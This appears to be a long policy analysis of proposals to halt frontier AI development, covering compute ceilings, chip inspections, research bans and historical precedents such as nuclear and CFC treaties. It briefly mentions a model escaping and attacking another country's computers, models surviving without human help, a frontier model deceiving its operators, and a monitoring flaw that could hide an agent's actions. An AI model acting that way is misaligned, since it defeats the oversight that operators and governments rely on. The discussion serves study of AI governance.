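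The 16-chip limit fits the ceiling fairly well. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations. They would pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so the approval rule for medium-sized runs would depend much more on people obeying it.

Inspectors in the monitored data centres would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, because chips that can reliably report their own use don't exist yet. Scher and colleagues want American and Chinese intelligence agencies to be able to verify compliance independently, so neither country would have to trust the other or the technical body.

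New chips will soon provide most of the world's computing power, but governments would still need to find old ones if the chips left unmonitored were enough to train a dangerous model.

The treaty would also have to reach countries that didn't sign it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The coalition would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join, and then impose sanctions. As a last resort, members could disrupt a project by other means.

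Scher and colleagues think this plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, though they say there was no political will for it. They propose that governments start with smaller steps, such as sharing information, and build up to the full treaty. The restrictions might then last for decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems.

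### Replacing the chips

The October 2026 proposal for a "hardwired pause" would switch production to inference-only chips and rely less on inspectors over time. While manufacturers changed over, governments would find and register the existing chips, and inspectors would check that their owners used them only for inference. Owners would retire the old chips as the new ones replaced them. Some of the new chips would have a single approved model built permanently into their circuits.

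Chips built around one model already exist, but few customers want hardware tied to a model that will soon be out of date. A pause would largely remove that drawback. In the version of their article published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for work they declare and open to scrutiny.

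The first few years would be the hardest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips take years to design and manufacture, and that replacing the old ones takes even longer. Until the old chips are replaced, the hardwired pause would need much the same registration and inspection as the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Fithian said the tools for verifying what existing chips are doing will take time to become reliable.

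Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a moratorium on making any new AI chips. They judge it easier to verify that a plant has shut down than to inspect what a working plant makes, since satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant is idle. The moratorium would restrict companies more, because they couldn't expand their AI services with inference-only chips. It would also leave every existing chip in place. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold within two years, so a moratorium would achieve less the later it started.

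### Starting with American companies

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, originally proposed that international coordination come before serious domestic regulation. In its scenario, *Plan A*, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues from the same group suggested that the United States might do better to regulate its own companies before seeking a wider agreement.

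Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and may steal American algorithms. This is their reply to the objection that slowing down would let China win.

The proposed temporary pause would give way to rules that allow some training. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research, so that it couldn't secretly use that compute to make its models more capable.

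Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days.

Under their preferred long-term system, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the law would cap it at, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. That cap is looser than it sounds, because a company that stayed at the maximum would run a risk of about 11% a year. The cap would also be hard to enforce, since assessors have no reliable way to tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk.

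#### Would a pause outlast the follower?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a leading country and a rival six months behind it. In the baseline, the rival needs 12 months to catch up if the leader stops, because it gets most of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn from them as the gap closes. Gan took both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the model's apparent support for Lifland and colleagues isn't independent evidence.

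Some of Gan's other results are less favourable to acting alone. If the rival keeps racing, certain domestic limits reduce the risk from the leader's own models but raise the world's overall risk of catastrophe, because they slow the leader late in the race, when the rival can catch up and build very capable models too.

Gan also asks how long a pause by both countries could last. Each has a reason to cheat, so each must be able to detect the other's cheating early enough to respond. If the countries keep adding chips during the pause, a cheater could reach the frontier faster every month, so monitoring has to keep improving. In Gan's main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the countries never agree to pause.

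The exact figures depend on assumptions about what each country would gain or lose, which nobody can measure well. But the general argument is sound, and it is a problem for Plan A, whose pause is supposed to last five years. It is also a reason to prefer a plan that stops production of chips that can be used for training, because anyone planning to cheat would then gain computing power much more slowly.

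### Can anyone verify limits on research?

A limit on training compute isn't enough if researchers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, while allowing work on narrower systems such as self-driving cars. They call such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think it is necessary.

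Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help governments check that others were obeying such a ban. They fall into four groups:

- **Secret projects.** Governments could reward whistleblowers, interview researchers and carry out searches under international warrants. A US programme that rewards people for reporting financial fraud has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.
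- **Declared companies.** Auditors could work full time inside the companies, and AI systems could screen code for banned research.
- **Declared chips.** Inspectors could check permitted training runs for new methods, which would be a sign that someone had done banned research.
- **Proliferation.** Governments could stop the development and spread of models that can do AI research themselves.

Scher says some of these measures aren't ready and others may turn out to be undesirable. The list includes lie detectors, for example, though scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening people.

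Governments would have fairly few people to watch. Scher thinks that tens of thousands of researchers, or perhaps only thousands, are relevant to frontier development. Most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. He guesses that total research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

Monitoring chips would miss a lot of the remaining research. According to an analysis that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is within the 16-chip limit. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. A secret group would therefore have trouble finding out which of its ideas mattered without using more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

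This gets harder if AI systems do the research. A government can interview a few thousand scientists, but the number of AI copies doing research would be limited only by the available chips. However, Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside the frontier companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and data on computer use, but couldn't change anything. The companies already collect much of this information, so governments could introduce the scheme sooner than they could introduce new chips. But the inspectors would be limited by any gaps in the companies' monitoring, such as the flaw at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

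### How long would a fixed threshold last?

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this number by g every year. After t years it takes C/g^t operations. A ceiling of T operations stops protecting anyone when the two are equal:

C/g^t = T, so t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

Suppose C, the compute initially needed to train a dangerous model, is 5 × 10^26, an illustrative figure five times the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Scher and colleagues propose a ceiling, T, of 10^24, so the model would initially need 500 times the permitted compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates from 3 to 60 for g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. The ceiling would last 5.7 years if g is 3 and 1.5 years if g is 60.

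The table adds an intermediate rate and two other limits for comparison.

| Limit in operations | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.0 year |
| 10^24 (Scher and colleagues' ceiling) | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^22 (Scher and colleagues' approval threshold) | 9.8 years | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |

The last row matters because inspectors would still see runs between 10^22 and 10^24 and could refuse to approve them. The treaty would still offer some protection if its main ceiling failed, at least against anyone who applied for approval.

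Lowering the ceiling a thousandfold, from 10^25 to 10^22, makes it last only about six years longer if methods improve at the slow rate, and less than two years longer at the fast rate. The pace of improvement matters more than the choice of threshold. If a ban on research cut that pace to a tenth, the main ceiling would last 57 years instead of 5.7 at the slow rate, or 15 years instead of 1.5 at the fast rate. This longer delay is the best argument for restricting research, but it assumes that the ban works and that progress slows in proportion to effort.

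The calculation also assumes that:

- methods improve at a steady rate, although a single breakthrough can be worth years of ordinary progress;
- improvements discovered in large runs work equally well in small ones, which isn't always true and would make the ceiling last longer if it failed;
- nobody can make a weaker model dangerous through post-training or by letting it run for longer, which would make the ceiling fail sooner; and
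- C is right, so that no cheaper model already has the dangerous ability.

Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. At g = 3, a limit that starts at 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. Eventually they would need to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable.

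### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, identifies 15 developments that could make a future halt much harder or impossible. He puts them in four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new ones | Someone defeats the monitoring |
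| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running for longer | Training spread across many sites; failed research limits | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without human help | None | None |
| Politics | None | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence |

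Political obstacles get the most attention in public debate, but Barnett thinks governments could still reverse most of them. For example, a new president can accept inspections that the last one refused. Governments can't reverse algorithmic progress in the same way, because researchers would still know the better algorithms.

Barnett is most pessimistic about dangerous models because a government can't prove that it has deleted one. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during ordinary training, and the largest published models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, so even an honest government would struggle to convince a rival that no copy remained. Inspectors would then have to extend their controls from large data centres to the very small ones that can run a finished model.

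Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, including any model that can substantially help to develop a more harmful successor. Anthropic's models may be getting close to that, since METR found in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Barnett says that nobody knows how to measure whether a model meets the definition, so governments might learn only afterwards that they were too late. That is a good reason to prepare early, but it also makes his warning hard to test.

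Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. These models are well below the frontier, but the technique weakens one proposed safeguard, which is to slow the connections between chips so that nobody can combine enough of them for a large training run.

Barnett's recommendations would cost much less than a halt. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. Some such measures could start soon. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks on where exported chips are, who uses them, and what for. They think the US government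 could introduce these checks in about a year.

### Would countries cheat or refuse?

**Secret programmes** are the most serious technical objection. Chip smuggling shows that governments don't know where all the chips are. *5G CATS* (2026) explains that US export controls govern sales but don't verify where the chips end up, and cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, $1 billion would buy about 32,000.

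Fithian answers that a cheat would need to divert far more chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. This is a good answer for a programme meant to move beyond today's frontier, especially as smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers. It is less convincing for a programme meant only to exceed 10^24 operations, which takes a few hundred times less compute than C in the calculation above. Smuggled chips are therefore a bigger problem for a strict treaty than for one that keeps the frontier where it is.

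Scher and colleagues accept that a secret project might succeed despite their proposed treaty. They think governments probably had no large hidden facilities in 2025 but might start building them as they came to see AI as more important. This is a reason to take a census of chips soon, even for governments that haven't decided whether they want a halt.

Any country with AI chips at military sites would be tempted to refuse inspections. Barnett suggests that satellite images, electricity use and sales records could provide some reassurance without letting a rival inside. If neither side trusted the monitoring, both could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm that they were off, though this would also end the income from inference. He points out that Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust.

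*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that geopolitics is destroying the political capacity for even a limited, verified slowdown. Eichengreen and colleagues reply that a pause would be a repeated game, in which each country would know that the others were watching and that it could lose much more from the agreement's collapse than it gained in the short term by cheating. But they admit that American and Chinese leaders may lack the patience for this. Their reply works only if leaders care about the long run and don't think that winning the race would end the game.

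**The drawbacks** would be considerable. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. A hardwired pause would do less harm because companies could keep expanding inference. But it would also protect companies that already have frontier models from new competitors, and Eichengreen and colleagues say governments would have to stop them from exploiting this.

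Whether a halt is worth these downsides depends mainly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of even a slowdown would outweigh its downsides. They still want governments to develop verification technology now, because their preferred way of slowing down would be impossible without preparation.

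Some critics worry most that a pause would concentrate power. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. An organisation that can find every large group of chips and question every leading researcher would have powers that a dictator would want.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing as now is even riskier, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off or impossible would be accepting a powerful inspectorate to prevent something they don't expect to happen. Multilateral control, the safeguard that MIRI also wants for its Off Switch, helps less than it might because the council would begin with only two members, one of them a one-party state.

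### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments said they would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

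On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit on November 18 and 19. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the new channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. But he warned against "illusions about the differences" between the countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

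If a model escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, the first country's government could use an alert channel to explain that the attack wasn't deliberate. The channel wouldn't stop the next training run, and the two governments' announcements of the dialogue include no limits on training, chip counts or data-centre inspections.

Shared testing methods might eventually help the two countries agree on what counts as a dangerous model. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends that countries with national AI institutes cooperate on the technical capacity for verification. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute could begin that work without a treaty.

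No known international body has the authority to count AI chips or inspect training runs. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' treaty and the verification authority in Scher's paper are both proposals. If the US and Chinese governments wanted a halt tomorrow, they would still have to agree on inspectors, train them and find the chips, while the number of chips kept growing.

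## What do past cases of technology restraint show?

Governments have built inspection systems from nothing for nuclear material and chemical weapons. Governments and scientists have also restricted other dangerous technologies, for periods ranging from seven months to more than fifty years. Restraint has worked best when the technology had few suppliers, outsiders could detect violations, and people had an alternative.

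### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms to make what they called recombinant DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on the dangers of such research, a 1973 meeting at Asilomar in California, to her plan.

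In April 1974 Berg brought together seven scientists from that conference, and they wrote an open letter that appeared in the journal Science on July 26. They asked researchers everywhere to stop some of the work until an international conference could assess the risks. According to *Trust in Science*, the letter covered experiments that would have given bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins, and experiments that would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in a cell.

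Many scientists protested against the 1970s moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar and partly lifted it. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* describes their agreement that each experiment's containment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this principle into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The European Molecular Biology Organization helped develop guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, according to Cassata and de Chadarevian's *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (2025).

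Nobody inspected laboratories during the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments, and any good molecular biology laboratory could have broken it. It probably held because the field was small, its members knew one another, and most of them depended on public grants and on journals that might have refused their papers. They also gave up little, since they could do other experiments during the seven months before the Asilomar conference.

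Commercial pressure was already growing during the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But the moratorium never had to withstand a race like the one to clone the insulin gene in 1977, when researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results.

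The dangers Berg and his colleagues feared did not appear. Researchers carried out millions of experiments over the next twenty years with no documented harm to public health. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists can pause experiments for a few months, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would have worked against a real danger.

### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities. The controversial kind makes viruses deadlier or easier to catch, usually to find out how a pandemic might start. In 2011 two teams revealed that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

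On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new funding for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It did so after accidents that year at US government laboratories, one of which may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a system for reviewing such projects before funding them.

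The government could do this quickly because it funded the research. It had no power over private funders or foreign governments, so the work remained legal. Scientists could answer some of the same questions with weakened viruses or by studying samples from nature, and few companies stood to lose money.

The boundary of the pause was hard to police because outsiders could read grant summaries and published papers but couldn't see what went on in a laboratory. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the pause covered bat coronavirus research that the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance was funding with a federal grant at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and officials let the work continue under conditions. Critics say the work broke the pause, while the NIH says it never met the definition of the research being paused. A ban on research that makes AI more capable would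 produce many disputes of this kind, because the people doing the research would usually know most about what it was for.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration estimated soon afterwards that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

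The second crash of a 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, the EU on March 12 and the United States on March 13. The FAA lifted its grounding after 20 months, in November 2020, and other authorities took longer.

No airline carried passengers on the aircraft during the grounding. Airlines had been flying only 387 of them, regulators knew who operated each one, and an airliner can't take off from a commercial airport in secret. The regulators also had clear legal authority. Laws on stopping dangerous machines are much older than aviation. Perez cites an 1893 act of Congress that required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes.

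While the 737 MAX was grounded, airlines could use older 737s or Airbus aircraft, but the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Regulators had only stopped airlines from flying the plane, so Boeing kept building it until January 2020, when it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage. Similarly, the June 2026 order against Anthropic did not restrict its training.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX had clear conditions for ending. Boeing had to change the software and some wiring, and pilots needed new training. Regulators could test each of these because engineers understood what had caused the crashes. Nobody can yet write a comparable list of repairs for a frontier model that deceives its operators.

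### Nuclear weapons since 1946

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could veto punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

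A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The United States, which was ahead, wanted to keep its advantage until it could trust the system of control, and the Soviet Union didn't want to stop while the United States still had that advantage.

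The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required less. Five countries could keep their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would pursue disarmament. Many also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, a partial substitute for having their own weapons.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members are keeping their promise:

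1. Each country declares its nuclear material and where it is.
2. Inspectors visit, usually every one, three or twelve months depending on the material, and sometimes at random. They count and weigh containers, take samples and leave cameras behind.
3. If the figures don't add up, the agency asks for an explanation and can ask for more access.
4. It reports serious cases to the UN Security Council and General Assembly, and governments decide what to do.

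For the most sensitive material, the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for at least a 90% chance of detecting that a country has diverted enough for one weapon, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. It had about $150 million for verification in 2022, a tiny fraction of what AI companies spend on data centres.

This system had a very large gap because it checked only the places that countries had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared sites, and inspectors learned how close it had come to building a weapon only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under ordinary inspection agreements.

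Governments then drew up the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit many undeclared places at 24 hours' notice. The IAEA still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

Seven countries without nuclear weapons have pursued them while belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but none got a bomb while it was a member. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Few countries could supply reactors or enrichment equipment, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Technical knowledge spread despite the treaty, and getting enriched uranium or plutonium remained the main obstacle to building a bomb.

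Inspectors also depend on governments to let them in. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans a similar kind of weapon. It came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the second Asilomar conference. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that individual scientists organised the conference, whereas the convention was a treaty between governments.

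The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the convention's official text, while also building the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect, and they learned the programme's scale from a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

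Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 because it thought inspectors would miss violations while exposing commercial and defence secrets. AI companies could object to inspections of their code for much the same reasons.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, thousands of which handle relevant substances. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has.

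Inspections haven't prevented every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

Chemical weapons are more heavily inspected than biological weapons, but they are also easier to inspect, so inspectors can't be credited with the whole difference between the two bans. A military stockpile of nerve agent fills warehouses, while someone can grow a dangerous bacterium from one small vial. Most armed forces also had conventional or nuclear weapons that they considered more useful than chemical or biological ones.

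### Ozone-depleting substances since 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists warned in 1974 that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987.

The Montreal Protocol began with a plan to halve CFC use by the end of the century. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments tightened it to a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in developing ones. Members couldn't trade the substances with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the substances covered.

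A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, produced about a quarter of them, but CFCs brought in only around 2% of its revenue, and it could also sell the replacements. DuPont resisted regulation for years, then announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were declaring almost no production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

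| Case | Who could stop it | What outsiders could see | Suppliers | What people gave up, and substitutes | How long, and who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists; later the NIH, through grants | Papers and talks | Any good molecular biology laboratory | Some experiments for a few months; other research continued | Seven months, then guidelines; no known breach of the moratorium |
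| Gain-of-function research | The US government, as funder | Grant summaries and papers | A few specialist laboratories | 21 projects, ten later exempted; safer methods for some questions | Three years and two months; critics and the NIH dispute one case |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Aviation regulators | Every flight | One | 387 aircraft; older 737s and Airbus models | 20 months in the US; nobody |
| Nuclear weapons | National governments; UN Security Council | Declared material, large plants, test explosions | Few for reactors and enrichment | The bomb, for most countries; civilian technology and allies' protection | Since 1970; seven members tried, and North Korea succeeded after leaving |
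| Biological weapons | Each government, for itself | Very little | Any country with a modest biotechnology industry | Weapons of doubtful military use; other weapons | Since 1975; the Soviet Union until about 1992 |
| Chemical weapons | Governments, with international inspectors | Stockpiles, chemical plants, victims | Thousands of plants | About 72,000 tonnes of weapons; other weapons | Since 1997; Syria, and Russia according to Britain |
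| CFCs | Governments | The gases themselves, in the air | A few large companies | CFCs; replacement chemicals | Since 1989; illegal producers, some of them in eastern China, from about 2012 |

### Is restraint more common than people think?

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states have held back from developing powerful technologies before. Governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up work on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust.

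Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that exist and forget the ones that don't. They may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He has compiled a list of about 160 candidate cases, but he describes the work as unfinished and says many of the cases need much more analysis. In *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he says he doesn't yet think restraint is warranted for AI.

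Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes a similar argument about commercially valuable technologies. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Scientists have barely pursued human cloning anywhere, apparently without governments having to coordinate. China imprisoned a Chinese researcher who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies.

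Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people tend to assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

These arguments show that technological progress isn't inevitable, but many of the examples don't involve the deliberate restraint that a halt would require. Penicillin was late because people overlooked it. Maas's list includes the flying shuttle, an improvement to the loom that inventors missed for thousands of years, and electric cars, which he says lost to petrol cars partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Early batteries were also poor. None of these examples shows how a government could stop companies from building something they badly want to build.

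AI Impacts, a research group, looked for examples closer to that problem. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, it examined three cases:

- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately cooling the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power** faces bans in some countries and expensive rules in others. The group says safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.
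- **Human challenge trials**, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month. Ethics boards and medical norms ruled them out until companies had tested several vaccines in other ways.

In all three cases, much of the restraint came from social norms. Regulators also had a strong reason to be cautious, because people would blame them for approving something harmful but not for blocking something good. Limits on use also slowed development. For example, companies that built fewer nuclear plants had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

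AI Impacts acknowledges the main weakness of its evidence. The benefits to society were enormous, but it isn't clear that any company or government could have captured them. For example, a drug company might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI companies, by contrast, expect to capture much of the value they create, and investors have already funded them on that basis.

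### The problem of selected cases

Nobody knows how often attempts at restraint succeed, because nobody has a complete list of attempts. Researchers who search for restrained technologies will find them, but 160 successes would be a success rate of 80% if there had been 200 attempts and about 3% if there had been 5,000. Including the forgotten cases that Maas worries about would raise the count of successes, but people also forget failed campaigns, and including those would lower the success rate.

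Researchers have studied even fewer cases closely. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs, human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as plausible examples of restraint, but says the group hasn't investigated them. The seven cases in the table above have a similar bias, because they are famous ones in which somebody at least started a ban, a pause or a treaty.

Some agreements to restrain military technology have failed. In 1899 many governments, including Germany's, agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders on the ground, which arguably kept to the wording, and both sides soon used gas shells anyway. In the 1930s the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany abandoned this rule early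 in the Second World War, and the United States did so within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Both agreements failed once countries were fighting for survival and thought the banned method would help them win. The chlorine attack also shows that rules with narrow technical definitions can be evaded. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if a developer found a way to make a model dangerous without a large training run.

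The record of successful bans is also biased toward easy cases, because governments probably ban the technologies they can most easily do without. That makes it weaker evidence about hard cases. Better substitutes for CFCs made stricter limits possible, and President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when the United States had a large nuclear arsenal. Both decisions had opponents, but governments gave up little by making them.

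### What nuclear inspections suggest for AI

Baker draws fairly optimistic lessons from the nuclear record about verifying a treaty on large-scale AI training. He found that the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, US–Soviet arms limits and nuclear test bans had no known major failures, although the weaker systems before them had several. He considered only whether governments could verify an AI treaty, not whether they should want one, and did the research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.

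He thinks that governments could reduce the main difficulties of inspecting AI chips to a level they have already managed with nuclear weapons. They would first need two things:

- A way to check what chips are doing that doesn't reveal secrets and isn't too expensive. Nuclear inspectors solved similar problems with simple tricks, such as counting the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design.
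- A limited inspection system that they can expand later. The IAEA began with research reactors, and Washington and Moscow relied on satellites before they let inspectors near their missiles.

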